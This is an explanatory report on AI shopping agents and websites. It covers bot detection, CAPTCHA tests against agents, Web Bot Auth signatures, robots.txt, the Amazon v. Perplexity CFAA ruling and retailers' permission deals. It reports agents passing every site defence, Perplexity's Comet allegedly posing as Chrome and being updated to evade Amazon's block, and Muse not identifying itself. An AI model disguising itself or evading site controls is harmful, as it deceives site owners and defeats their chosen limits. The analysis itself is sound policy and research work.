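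At the garden shop, this exposes a scraper using the crawler's name, because it comes from the wrong address. The cloud agent may stand out too, since customers rarely shop from a data centre. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always connected from a single network, but two other cloud agents each used more than thirty, including home connections. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's program also used many networks, more than a thousand in all. It gave a browser's name and sent about six requests for each question. Of 100 requests checked at random, only 38 came from hosting companies.

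Address lists can let bots in and keep people out. Fayolle and colleagues found that even very simple scrapers got past one of Cloudflare's free filters, apparently because they were running on university addresses with a good reputation. A customer who uses a privacy service that routes her traffic through a data centre could be mistaken for a bot and blocked.

A site owner can also accidentally block a visitor she wants. Google's search crawler, Googlebot, gathers pages that Google may also use for AI. In July, Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*, warned that Cloudflare's new default settings, due on 15 September, could shut Googlebot out of sites that refused AI training. For a shop, disappearing from Google is a much bigger problem than AI agents. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls that let a site refuse training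 and stay in search results. Cloudflare developed them as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

Blocking doesn't remove copies that an AI company already has. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse pages they fetched for one user to answer another user's question, and that answers can be out of date by 30 minutes to a day or more. So the garden shop might keep appearing in answers for a while after its owner blocks the programs that fetch pages. These services can also store failed fetches, so a page she blocks by accident may stay missing after she unblocks it.

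Since July 2026, all Cloudflare customers have been able to manage search, agent and training bots separately, according to the company's *Your site, your rules* (2026). In November, Cloudflare announced tools for seeing and controlling personal agents (*See the agents, set the terms*, 2026). Cloudflare sells these services, so its announcements are not good evidence of how many agents the services catch.

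### Why Maria's agent looks like Maria

Almost everything the garden shop can check about the browser agent is also true of Maria. The agent's requests come from her home IP address, which has a clean record because she has shopped from it for years.

Programs also set up encrypted connections differently, and sites can use those differences as a fingerprint. But when an agent works through Chrome, Chrome sets up the connection, just as it does for a person. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Chrome produced the same three connection fingerprints for a person as for Anthropic's Claude extension.

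The browser reports the screen size, fonts and number of processor cores of Maria's laptop. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that three agents from different makers had identical browser fingerprints on a Mac, because the fingerprint mostly described the Mac. Finally, the browser attaches the cookie that keeps Maria logged in, so the shop identifies the agent as Maria.

The cloud agent has none of these advantages. It runs on a machine that is new to the shop, often with settings no customer would have. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, reported 13 processor cores and an unusual screen size on every visit.

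### Puzzles and behaviour

A site that can't identify a visitor can test it. A CAPTCHA sets a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A proof-of-work test makes the visitor's computer do a calculation, which takes very little computing power for one shopper but a lot for a scraper requesting a million pages. Other tests run in the background and look for signs of automation.

Fayolle and colleagues set up nine sites with different defences, alone or in combination, and tried to get in with simple scrapers, scripted browsers and the six AI agents. The proof-of-work test stopped the simple scrapers but none of the agents. One CAPTCHA stopped most of the agents, and combinations of defences stopped more. But two agents that run on the user's own computer, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got through every defence when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. They ran the tests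 in January and February 2026, and newer models are probably better at such puzzles.

The same researchers had more success at recognising agents than at stopping them. A classifier that combined network, connection and browser traits identified the right tool in 99.3% of visits. But all the human visits came from the researchers' own two laptops, so the test gives little evidence of how often such a system would mistake a real customer for an agent.

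Wang and colleagues used a broader human sample, asking 56 students to book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site. They also ran seven agents through the same tasks about a thousand times each. Several agents entered a whole phrase at once, jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the screen, or scrolled in sudden steps. The students typed more slowly and much less evenly. A classifier trained on this behaviour was right almost every time and detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's system detected one.

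This is the most promising way to catch Maria's agent, because its movements are the only signal that doesn't come from her. It may stop working, because makers could change how their agents behave. Students also don't represent every customer. Someone who dictates text or navigates by keyboard may fill a field in one go and never touch the mouse.

Even a small error rate matters at a busy shop. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visitors a day, 200 of them agents, and its detector catches 99% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 198 agents and 98 people, so about a third of the visitors it turned away would be potential customers. The owner could give flagged visitors a puzzle instead of refusing them, but that would annoy the 98 people, and the agents most like Maria's are the ones that solved the puzzles.

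### Login pages

A login page stops the crawler, which has no account. It also stops the cloud agent unless the user signs in for it. It doesn't stop Maria's agent, which is already logged in. Learning platforms have the same problem with students' agents.

If the shop put its whole catalogue behind a login, search engines couldn't read it, and few people would open an account just to look at a spade. Requiring a login only for orders makes more sense.

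An account does give the owner some options that don't depend on spotting an agent. She can limit how many pairs of gloves one account may buy, which works equally well on people and software. She can also ask for a fresh confirmation at payment. Staufer and colleagues found four agents that already protect their users by asking for approval at risky steps such as logging in or paying. If the owner is sure that software is using Maria's account, she can close it, but then she loses a regular customer.

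### Web Bot Auth, a signature for honest agents

Engineers are working on a way for agents to prove who made them, known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a draft standard in September. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. It works as follows:

1. The agent's maker creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
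2. Before sending a request, the agent uses the private key to sign at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the public key. The signature includes an expiry time, which should be no more than 24 hours away.
3. The agent sends the request along with the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the address of the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature against it.
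5. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own policy. It may admit the agent, slow it down or refuse it.

Anyone can copy a bot's name, but only someone with the private key can produce a new valid signature. A person who intercepts a signed request may be able to resend it to the same site until it expires. The signature shows that whoever controls the published address vouches for the key, but not that the agent is harmless or that anyone has authorised its task. For privacy, Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals, so the garden shop would learn which company's agent had visited but not that Maria had sent it.

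Signatures would help the owner if she wanted to admit a few agents she trusted and refuse impostors, but they don't expose an agent that doesn't sign. Most requests are unsigned, including those Maria makes by hand, and a site that receives one "has learned nothing about the sender", in the draft's words. If the shop refused every unsigned request, it would refuse nearly all its customers.

Agent makers also need a reason to sign their requests, because signing makes their products easier to block. Of the 30 agents in the index, only ChatGPT Agent did so. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, it got stuck at Cloudflare's background check, probably because of something in its request headers, while Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw passed. Few makers will want to sign as long as sites treat unidentified agents better than signed ones. Sites could change this by offering signed agents benefits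 such as faster or paid access.

### Was robots.txt ever meant to bind anyone?

If technology can't expose agents that hide, the law could require them to respect a site owner's stated wishes. Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive and was involved when robots.txt began, thinks this would be a mistake. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, Kahle (2025) urged internet engineers not to add AI terms to robots.txt, partly because doing so would invite legislators to enforce it. He wrote that the aim in 1994 was to keep robots from accidentally moving a webcam or altering a mailing list, and that the standard worked for a while as a voluntary system.

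His better argument is that the files are often wrong. A technician adds a rule to deal with a temporary problem and nobody removes it. At the Library of Congress, one such rule kept robots away from public-domain material. The rule was not library policy, but a deputy librarian could not get it removed. On large platforms, the file also gives the company power over pages its users wrote.

People can put an old convention to a new use, and there is some evidence that they have. Of the 18 start-ups that disallowed training crawlers in October 2026, 15 named the crawler, which is hard to do by accident, although Mehri and colleagues caution that a template may have supplied the name. A rule against all bots is weaker evidence of what an owner thinks about AI, and may well predate the technology.

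TollBit's *Two governments, one message* (2026) replies that an honour system leaves website owners to bear the burden of everyone else's bad behaviour. TollBit sells tools for controlling bots, so it gains if owners agree. It ran commercial scraping services against 30 publishers' sites and found that none fetched robots.txt and all posed as Chrome. Commercial scrapers are a poor guide to AI agents in general, but the test shows that publishers can't rely on robots.txt.

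TollBit supports New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which the State Senate had passed by June 2026. The bill would require crawlers to state their product, company and purpose, but it wouldn't make robots.txt binding. This avoids Kahle's complaint about outdated files, because crawlers would have to identify themselves truthfully whatever a site's robots.txt file said. The garden shop would probably gain little, since the bill gives the right to sue to news organisations.

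## Can a website owner sue over an AI agent that a customer sent?

The owner of the garden shop can block the crawler and often the cloud agent, but the agent in Maria's own browser will probably get through. A shopkeeper who can't get rid of an unwanted visitor can rely on trespass law. The nearest equivalent for websites in the United States has been the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the CFAA probably doesn't help a website against the maker of an agent that works through the customer's browser.

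### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The dispute was over Comet, Perplexity's browser, and its built-in agent, which the court calls the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October, Amazon (2025) said it had noticed the agent in the store in early August, posing as Google Chrome, and had asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. According to the letter, Perplexity refused, Amazon added a technical barrier, and Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours to get around it.

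Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. She thought the question was close, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). But she expected Amazon to win because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity, even if its customers had.

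Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused the order before it could take effect on 17 March. On 4 August the court cancelled the order.

Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

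The lawsuit is still undecided. The Ninth Circuit ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to the lower court.

### Who entered Amazon's computers?

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information from it. Amazon must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The three judges addressed only the access requirement. They took "access" to mean "entering a computer system itself", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

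Whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers depended on how Comet works:

1. The customer's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which sends any further request to Amazon.

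Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The judges then considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon by using the Assistant as its tool. They decided that it had not, because the customer accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

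The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits, so a broad reading could have made it a crime for customers to help Perplexity get in. California's statute defines access more broadly, but the judges thought it still concerned the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, so the claim under that statute failed too.

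The weakest step is the one from Perplexity's servers to the customer. When Maria uses the Assistant, Perplexity's servers choose each click and software on her laptop carries it out, so Perplexity arguably causes the access. A friend who tells Maria over the phone which buttons to press has not entered the shop's website, but in that case Maria presses the buttons herself.

One of the judges, Eric Tung, had suggested a similar view when the court heard the appeal, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. His colleague John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

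A court could reach a different result for a more independent agent. Cooley notes that the result might change if the maker had more control over the agent, or if its servers contacted the website directly. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, adds that courts will now have to look closely at how much a maker helps its users. He says the maker becomes the one who acts at some "currently invisible line". He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

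Goldman compares the case with two older ones. In one, a court held that customers of a remote video-recording service made the copies themselves, because they pressed the button. In the other, Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers ran the software and RMG passed their requests through its own internet addresses to make them harder to block. Perplexity's servers also stay involved after the customer has the software, but they send instructions to it rather than pass on her requests.

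Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon argued, for instance, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. The judges found this weak and abstract, and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### How the ruling fits with earlier cases

The case most helpful to Amazon is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Users had given their Facebook logins to Power Ventures, a company that gathered their social-network accounts in one place. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit let Facebook withdraw the company's permission even though the users had consented. Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving its warning letter. Chesney's injunction followed much the same reasoning.

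The judges in Amazon's case found that Power Ventures' service worked differently, because the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The 2016 court had also focused on permission and largely assumed access. The 2026 ruling instead depended on who was accessing the site, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out. A closer match was *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The court declined to hold the extension's maker liable under the CFAA, though the Assistant does much more than that extension did.

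*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that someone exceeds authorised access by entering an off-limits part of a computer, but not by using a permitted part for a bad reason.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a data company was copying LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view. The Ninth Circuit ruled that collecting public data in this way is not access without authorisation.

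The table applies these cases to three kinds of agent. Only the first row is based on a ruling about an AI agent, and the other two are inferences from the older cases.

| How the agent works | Whose computer contacts the site? | The maker's likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| In the customer's own browser | The customer's | Probably not liable, because the customer accesses the site |
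| On the maker's servers, reading public pages | The maker's | Probably not liable, because anyone may read them |
| On the maker's servers, signed in to a customer's account after the owner has objected | The maker's | At risk, as Power Ventures was |

The CFAA is now least useful to website owners against the agents that are hardest to block. An agent that runs on its maker's servers is easier to recognise, and the website owner may still have a claim if the agent signs in to customers' accounts. Amazon can keep trying to block Comet, but it can probably no longer use its strongest legal threat if blocking fails.

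The ruling may also make blocking harder. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that makers avoid connecting their own servers directly to the websites their agents use. A maker that follows this advice will have its agent work from the customer's computer, as Maria's does.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If the disputed statement was about how Comet communicates with Amazon, proving it false could revive the CFAA claim. However, this is only an allegation, and Amazon made it just after losing in the appeals court.

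### Contract, and the customer's own risk

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A contract claim can succeed where a CFAA claim fails, as it did for LinkedIn against hiQ. After hiQ won under the CFAA, a lower court ruled that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using fake ones. Ropes & Gray report that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

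Amazon may find this route harder, because Perplexity may never have agreed to its terms. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's rules on agents apply to users who deploy or allow an agent, not to outside companies such as Perplexity. Any breach of those rules would be the customer's. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted the terms, for instance by opening accounts to test Comet.

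Amazon could also sue for tortious interference, a claim that an outsider knowingly led someone to break a contract. The claim fits the facts fairly well, since Amazon had told Perplexity about its rules and Perplexity kept offering customers a way to break them. But Amazon would have to prove a loss, and it makes a sale when the Assistant buys something. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, but any loss from that would be hard to calculate.

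WSGR Data Advisor mentions another possible claim, under the US copyright rules against bypassing technical locks. Amazon put up a barrier, but these rules protect access to copyrighted works, and a customer reordering gloves is not trying to copy one.

The ruling treats the customer as the person who accesses Amazon, so Goldman wonders whether Amazon could also sue her under the CFAA. She is probably fairly safe while her account is open, because her password lets her into the pages the agent uses. Under *Van Buren*'s reasoning, using an unapproved tool looks more like misuse of permitted access than unauthorized access.

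IAPP goes further and slightly overstates *Van Buren*, reading it as holding that a breach of a website's conditions is not enough for a CFAA claim. The Supreme Court left open whether limits in a contract could count. A customer who kept returning after Amazon had closed her account would be in a worse position.

A shop would have little reason to sue a customer for breach of contract, because the suit would cost far more than the shop could recover and would bring bad publicity. Closing the customer's account is much cheaper and doesn't require a judge, so customers have more reason to fear losing their accounts than being sued.

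Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026. Customers who had sent Muse to shop saw a message that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. Constantin notes that Amazon was relying on contract law rather than hacking law, as in its new complaint against Perplexity. The message also tells customers that they are the ones breaking the rules, which would help Amazon justify closing their accounts later.

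Amazon said that Meta's assistant, Muse, did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and that anything a user shares goes into secure storage.

### Trespass to a server

Trespass to chattels is a common-law claim for interfering with someone's movable property. US courts began applying it to computers in the 1990s, and a server counts because it is equipment that someone owns. The claim suits website owners in some ways, since it applies to people who never agreed to any terms and carries none of the CFAA's criminal penalties.

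The best-known success for a website was *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge ran an auction-comparison site, and its program visited eBay about 100,000 times a day, or one to two per cent of eBay's traffic. eBay objected and blocked some of the program's internet addresses, but Bidder's Edge used others. A federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. The load was small, but he reasoned that if he allowed it, other companies would do the same and together could overwhelm eBay's system. The New Jersey judges who upheld a residents' association's ban were worried instead that too many owners would copy an exclusion.

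California's supreme court narrowed the claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. The emails did not damage or slow Intel's computers. The court ruled that Intel had to show actual or threatened harm to the system itself, and that annoying or distracting employees was not enough.

An owner would struggle to meet that test against Maria's agent. Reordering gloves puts about the same load on the garden shop's server whether Maria or her software clicks the buttons. A shop whose site slowed down because thousands of agents were checking its prices every minute would have better evidence of harm, but each customer would have caused only a little of it. To sue the agent's maker instead, the shop would have to show that the maker was responsible for all those visits. The Ninth Circuit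 expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions.

Courts could revive the claim by dropping the requirement of harm, which would protect websites much as the law protects land. Someone who walks across a field can be liable even if the grass is unharmed. The law has protected movable property less, partly because its owner can defend it without a court, as a website owner does by blocking access. The best argument for dropping the requirement is that the owner has a stronger case for legal help if blocking no longer works against agents in customers' browsers.

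Goldman asks why the law should not support Amazon's clearly stated wish to keep these agents out. But he also expects website operators to stretch any legal power they receive too far. A legal claim that required no proof of harm would work against a price-comparison site or a web archive as well as a shopping agent.

### Should customers have a right to send an agent?

Wu, a former New York lawyer, makes the opposite proposal in a 2026 commentary for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest. Wu argues that the law should presume that a user's agent is authorised, because the shop has already let the customer in and she is choosing to use software instead of doing the task by hand.

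EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, similarly says that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The blog Educated Guesswork compares such an agent to an executive's personal assistant and says that a similar service for $100 a month would greatly improve many people's lives. It also warns that users have to trust the agent a great deal, because it carries out transactions as them.

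A presumption would spare people from checking every site's rules before their agents visit. Goldman worries that contract-based barriers could expose people to serious legal trouble over ordinary daily activities. The Knight First Amendment Institute told the Ninth Circuit that journalists and researchers who study online platforms also use tools that work through volunteers' accounts. If courts held that using those tools was hacking, a platform could stop outsiders from investigating it.

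Deciding what would overcome the presumption is difficult. If a line in the terms of service is enough, every large shop will add one and the presumption will soon mean very little. If the owner has to prove harm, websites will lose a power that ordinary shops have. Most shops wouldn't mind if Maria sent a friend to collect her gloves, but one that did mind could turn the friend away. Amazon had objected to Comet repeatedly and in writing, so a presumption that applied only when the owner was silent would not have settled its case.

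Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison supports openness better than it supports a right to refuse. A delivery app deals with the restaurant as a separate business, while Comet works inside an account that Amazon has already given the customer. But the Assistant sends screenshots of the customer's session to another company, which tells it what to do next, so it isn't quite like the customer's own hands either.

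A sensible compromise would presume that an agent is authorised when the owner has said nothing, and let the owner refuse agents by giving their maker clear notice. A maker that disguised its agent after such a notice would be liable, but the customer would not. Amazon would then have a fairly strong claim, because Perplexity refused to let its agent be identified. The garden shop's owner would only have to notify a handful of makers instead of pursuing her own customers. She would still need a way to find out that a disguised agent had visited, which this compromise doesn't provide.

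All of these cases are American. In the European Union, the Court of Justice held in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) that a website could use its terms to restrict how others use its data, even if neither copyright nor the special EU right in databases protected the data. Contract is therefore an important tool for European owners too. Banking is different, because the EU's 2015 payment services directive gives customers something close to a right to delegate. If a customer consents, her bank must let a licensed company check her online account or make payments from it, but the company must identify itself to the bank.

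## When does a ban turn into a system of permissions?

A European bank must admit any licensed company that its customer has authorised, but an American online shop can still choose which agents to admit. Several of the largest shops now forbid agents in general while they negotiate with the companies that make them. The ban is partly an opening position in those negotiations, because it establishes that an agent needs permission, and the shop can then ask for something in return.

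### eBay's ban and its exceptions

eBay started with its robots.txt files. Around July or August 2025 it told every automated agent to stay out of customers' shopping carts, except Google's shopping bot. That autumn it added a "Robot & Agent Policy" to the main site's file, according to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025). The policy prohibited scraping, "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by large language models, and any automated process that tries to place orders "without human review". After the article appeared, eBay added blocks that named Perplexity, Anthropic, Amazon and a few others.

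The wording closely resembled that of a policy Shopify, which supplies software to online shops, had introduced earlier in 2025. Retailers seem to copy one another's rules on agents, much as airlines copied Southwest's rule on robots.

A robots.txt file is only a request, so eBay next changed its contract with users. It posted a new user agreement on 20 January 2026, which applied to existing users from 20 February. *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* (Morton, 2026) compares the old and new versions. The old agreement already prohibited robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of using eBay, "except with the prior express permission of eBay". The new one kept all of this and added examples in brackets, which repeat the robots.txt policy's wording on agents and human review.

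The change was smaller than headlines about a new ban made it seem, because an AI agent is an automated means of using a website and the old agreement arguably already covered it. The new wording removed the doubt and left eBay free to make exceptions.

It also doesn't exempt agents whose orders are checked by a person. Orders placed without human review are only one example in the list, and the general ban covers automated access "for any purpose". If Maria told her agent to find a second-hand spade on eBay and then placed the order herself, the agent would still need eBay's permission under the literal text.

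In practice eBay has been more lenient. It had agreed to test OpenAI's Operator agent in January 2025, and that October its chief executive, Jamie Iannone, told investors that the company was testing both its own shopping agent and outside ones. Outsiders had to guess how this affected the ban. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* describes OpenAI as having permission, while EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* says only that the ban "presumably" exempts it.

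eBay has no general objection to AI, either. In an August 2026 interview with Brady (2026), in *eBay CEO Jamie Iannone’s playbook embraces Gen Z and a cautious approach*, Iannone praised a tool that writes listings from a photograph, and said that American sellers who use it list 50% more items. More listings bring eBay more commission.

eBay's policy became less clear in November 2026, when the company started blocking some agents, including Meta's Muse. One reader of The Verge had been getting a daily round-up of eBay's watch listings from Muse for weeks before the agent reported that the site had blocked it. Apetrei (2026) reports in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* that access was still inconsistent on 12 November. eBay's spokesperson, Sybille St. Arromand, said the company was talking to potential partners. She later said there was no blanket ban and that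 eBay permits AI search, discovery and some agent-assisted navigation. The company did not explain why Muse had lost access.

eBay is now extending the rule to Depop, the fashion resale site it bought in 2026. From 1 January 2027, Depop's American terms will include almost the same clause, again with an exception for agents that have express permission. The terms for the rest of the world will not mention AI agents, according to Morton (2026), in *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver*.

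The permission clause alone is weak evidence that eBay is bargaining, because it was in the agreement before the company added anything about AI agents. The tests with OpenAI, the exception for Google's bot and the talks with potential partners are better evidence. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an e-commerce analyst, told Modern Retail that every retailer would eventually accept AI companies that agree to a partnership and refuse the rest.

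Other retailers have behaved much as he predicted. Walmart agreed in October 2025 to sell its goods inside ChatGPT, and soon afterwards published instructions that prohibited AI agents from making transactions on its own site. It deleted the instructions after Kaziukėnas posted a screenshot. Shopify's 2025 policy prohibited agents from completing a payment without a final human check. By November 2026, according to Apetrei, Shopify had opened a catalogue of one billion listings so that agents could buy for shoppers.

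Some bans aren't meant to start a negotiation. A nightclub that throws out people with smart glasses isn't asking Meta for anything, and no payment from Meta would solve its problem. A shop has a reason to bargain because an agent can bring it customers.

### Amazon's agent on other people's websites

Amazon keeps outside agents off its own site but sends its own agent to other merchants' sites. Amazon's Shop Direct feature lets customers browse products from other brands' websites without leaving Amazon. Some of these products have a "Buy for Me" button. When a customer presses it, an AI agent buys the product from the brand's site, using the payment and delivery details the customer has already given Amazon, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026). Amazon said in November 2025 that the number of products had grown from 65,000 to more than 500,000,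 as *Why some independent brands are upset with Amazon’s new ‘Buy for Me’* (2026) reports.

Some merchants did not know that Amazon's AI tool was offering their products. *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the experience of Sarah Burzio, who sells stationery but does not sell on Amazon. She noticed a burst of Christmas orders from meaningless email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". She told Bloomberg that she was untroubled at first because "we were getting customers", but then people began to complain.

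Amanda Stewart, who founded a children's clothing brand, found 4,000 of her products on Amazon and had received about 16 orders through the feature, The Decoder reports. Another affected merchant, Angie Chua, started a survey that drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed their products without consent, according to Modern Retail (2026). The survey shows that other brands reported similar experiences, but it can't establish how common they were because respondents chose to take part.

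Value Added Resource's *Amazon's "Buy For Me" Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* quotes another merchant who worried about chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment after the customer disputes it. The merchant said Amazon had listed the products at a markup, charged the customer's card on the merchant's site and provided no process for returns. The merchant put the total exposure at under $10,000.

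According to The Information, Amazon says that retailers can opt out at any time and that the feature is an experiment to help sellers reach new customers. This is hard to reconcile with Amazon's complaint about Perplexity's Comet, in which it said that outside applications should "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate". With an opt-out, a merchant can refuse only after she discovers that she is participating. Amazon's position is, in effect, that an agent needs permission to enter Amazon's store but may enter a small merchant's until she objects.

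In Amazon's favour, the email addresses on its orders showed where the orders came from, whereas Amazon complained that Comet posed as an ordinary browser. But Burzio could not have learned the source before the first orders arrived.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also expects to "find ways to partner" with outside shopping agents over time, so Amazon's ban may not be permanent. If Amazon negotiates, it will have much more bargaining power than Burzio, because far more of an agent's users will want to buy from Amazon than from any one stationery shop.

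### Four kinds of permission

The simplest form of permission is an allowlist, a list of approved visitors that excludes everyone else. eBay's rule for shopping carts allows only Google's bot. An allowlist is easy to write, but the shop has to be sure that a visitor really is the one on the list. Other bots can easily copy a name, so signed requests would make allowlists more useful.

A partner deal adds a contract with the agent's maker. The contract can set a commission, require the agent to show current prices, or limit how the maker uses customer data. It also helps with detection, as food companies' power over potato growers did. A shop can't see what happens on Maria's laptop, but the maker knows how its agent behaves and risks losing access if it breaks the contract.

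Under the third arrangement, the visitor pays. Cloudflare announced one such service, pay per crawl, in July 2025. A website sets a price for each request. If a crawler asks for a page without offering to pay, it receives a message that payment is required and what the price is. It can then ask again and agree to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the website.

Charging for access suits a publisher better than a shop. A crawler copies articles and may send no readers back, so the publisher has reason to charge for every page. If a shop charged Maria's agent to look at gloves, the agent might look elsewhere. Taking a commission on completed sales makes more sense for most shops, although a small charge might discourage agents that check thousands of prices and never buy.

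The payment networks offer a fourth route. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, and Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol. The details differ, but a verified-agent scheme works roughly like this:

1. The network checks the company that makes the agent and registers it.
2. The customer links her card to the agent and sets limits, such as $60 for gardening gloves this week.
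3. The network issues a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and within those limits.
4. At the checkout, the agent presents the token with proof of its identity.
5. The network or the customer's bank approves the payment, or declines it if it exceeds the limits.

A shop that accepts such payments doesn't need a separate deal with every agent's maker. The scheme helps less with agents that only browse, for example to compare prices, because they never present a token.

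### From keeping agents out to telling them how to behave

Once a shop admits some agents, it has to decide what they may do. In Smith's terms, it moves from exclusion to governance. To enforce a ban, the shop only has to know that an agent is there, but conditional permission requires it to write rules for the agent's conduct and check whether the agent follows them.

Human confirmation is probably the most common condition so far, since both eBay and Shopify put it in their policies. It should prevent some mistaken purchases and make it harder for customers to dispute orders they approved. But the shop sees only a click on the "buy" button, which software can produce as easily as a person, so it needs the customer's bank or the agent's maker to confirm that the customer approved the order. The condition also removes some of the benefit of having an agent, such as being able to bid in an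 eBay auction that ends while the customer is asleep.

Spending limits are easier to enforce, because the payment network can block a transaction without any information about the agent's reasoning. They cap the damage from a mistake but don't prevent the mistake itself, so an agent with a $60 limit can still buy the wrong gloves.

Liability may be the hardest condition to negotiate. If an agent orders ten spades when the customer wanted one, the shop, the agent's maker, the customer and her bank will each want someone else to pay for the return. One solution is to settle the question in advance, as Depop does with its sellers. Depop forbids bots in general but has long allowed sellers to use outside software that lists an item on several marketplaces at once, because it has told them who pays when this goes wrong. The seller must promptly remove an item that sells elsewhere and refund the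 buyer if it sells twice.

Some problems need a rule about conduct whether or not the shop permits agents. In October 2026, The Verge found that Muse could reserve goods at The RealReal, a site for second-hand designer clothes, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart, Apetrei reports. The company responded by updating its system for dealing with bots. A limit on how long any account can hold an item would have stopped both agents and people from doing this, without the shop having to recognise which accounts were using an agent.

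### What blocking costs

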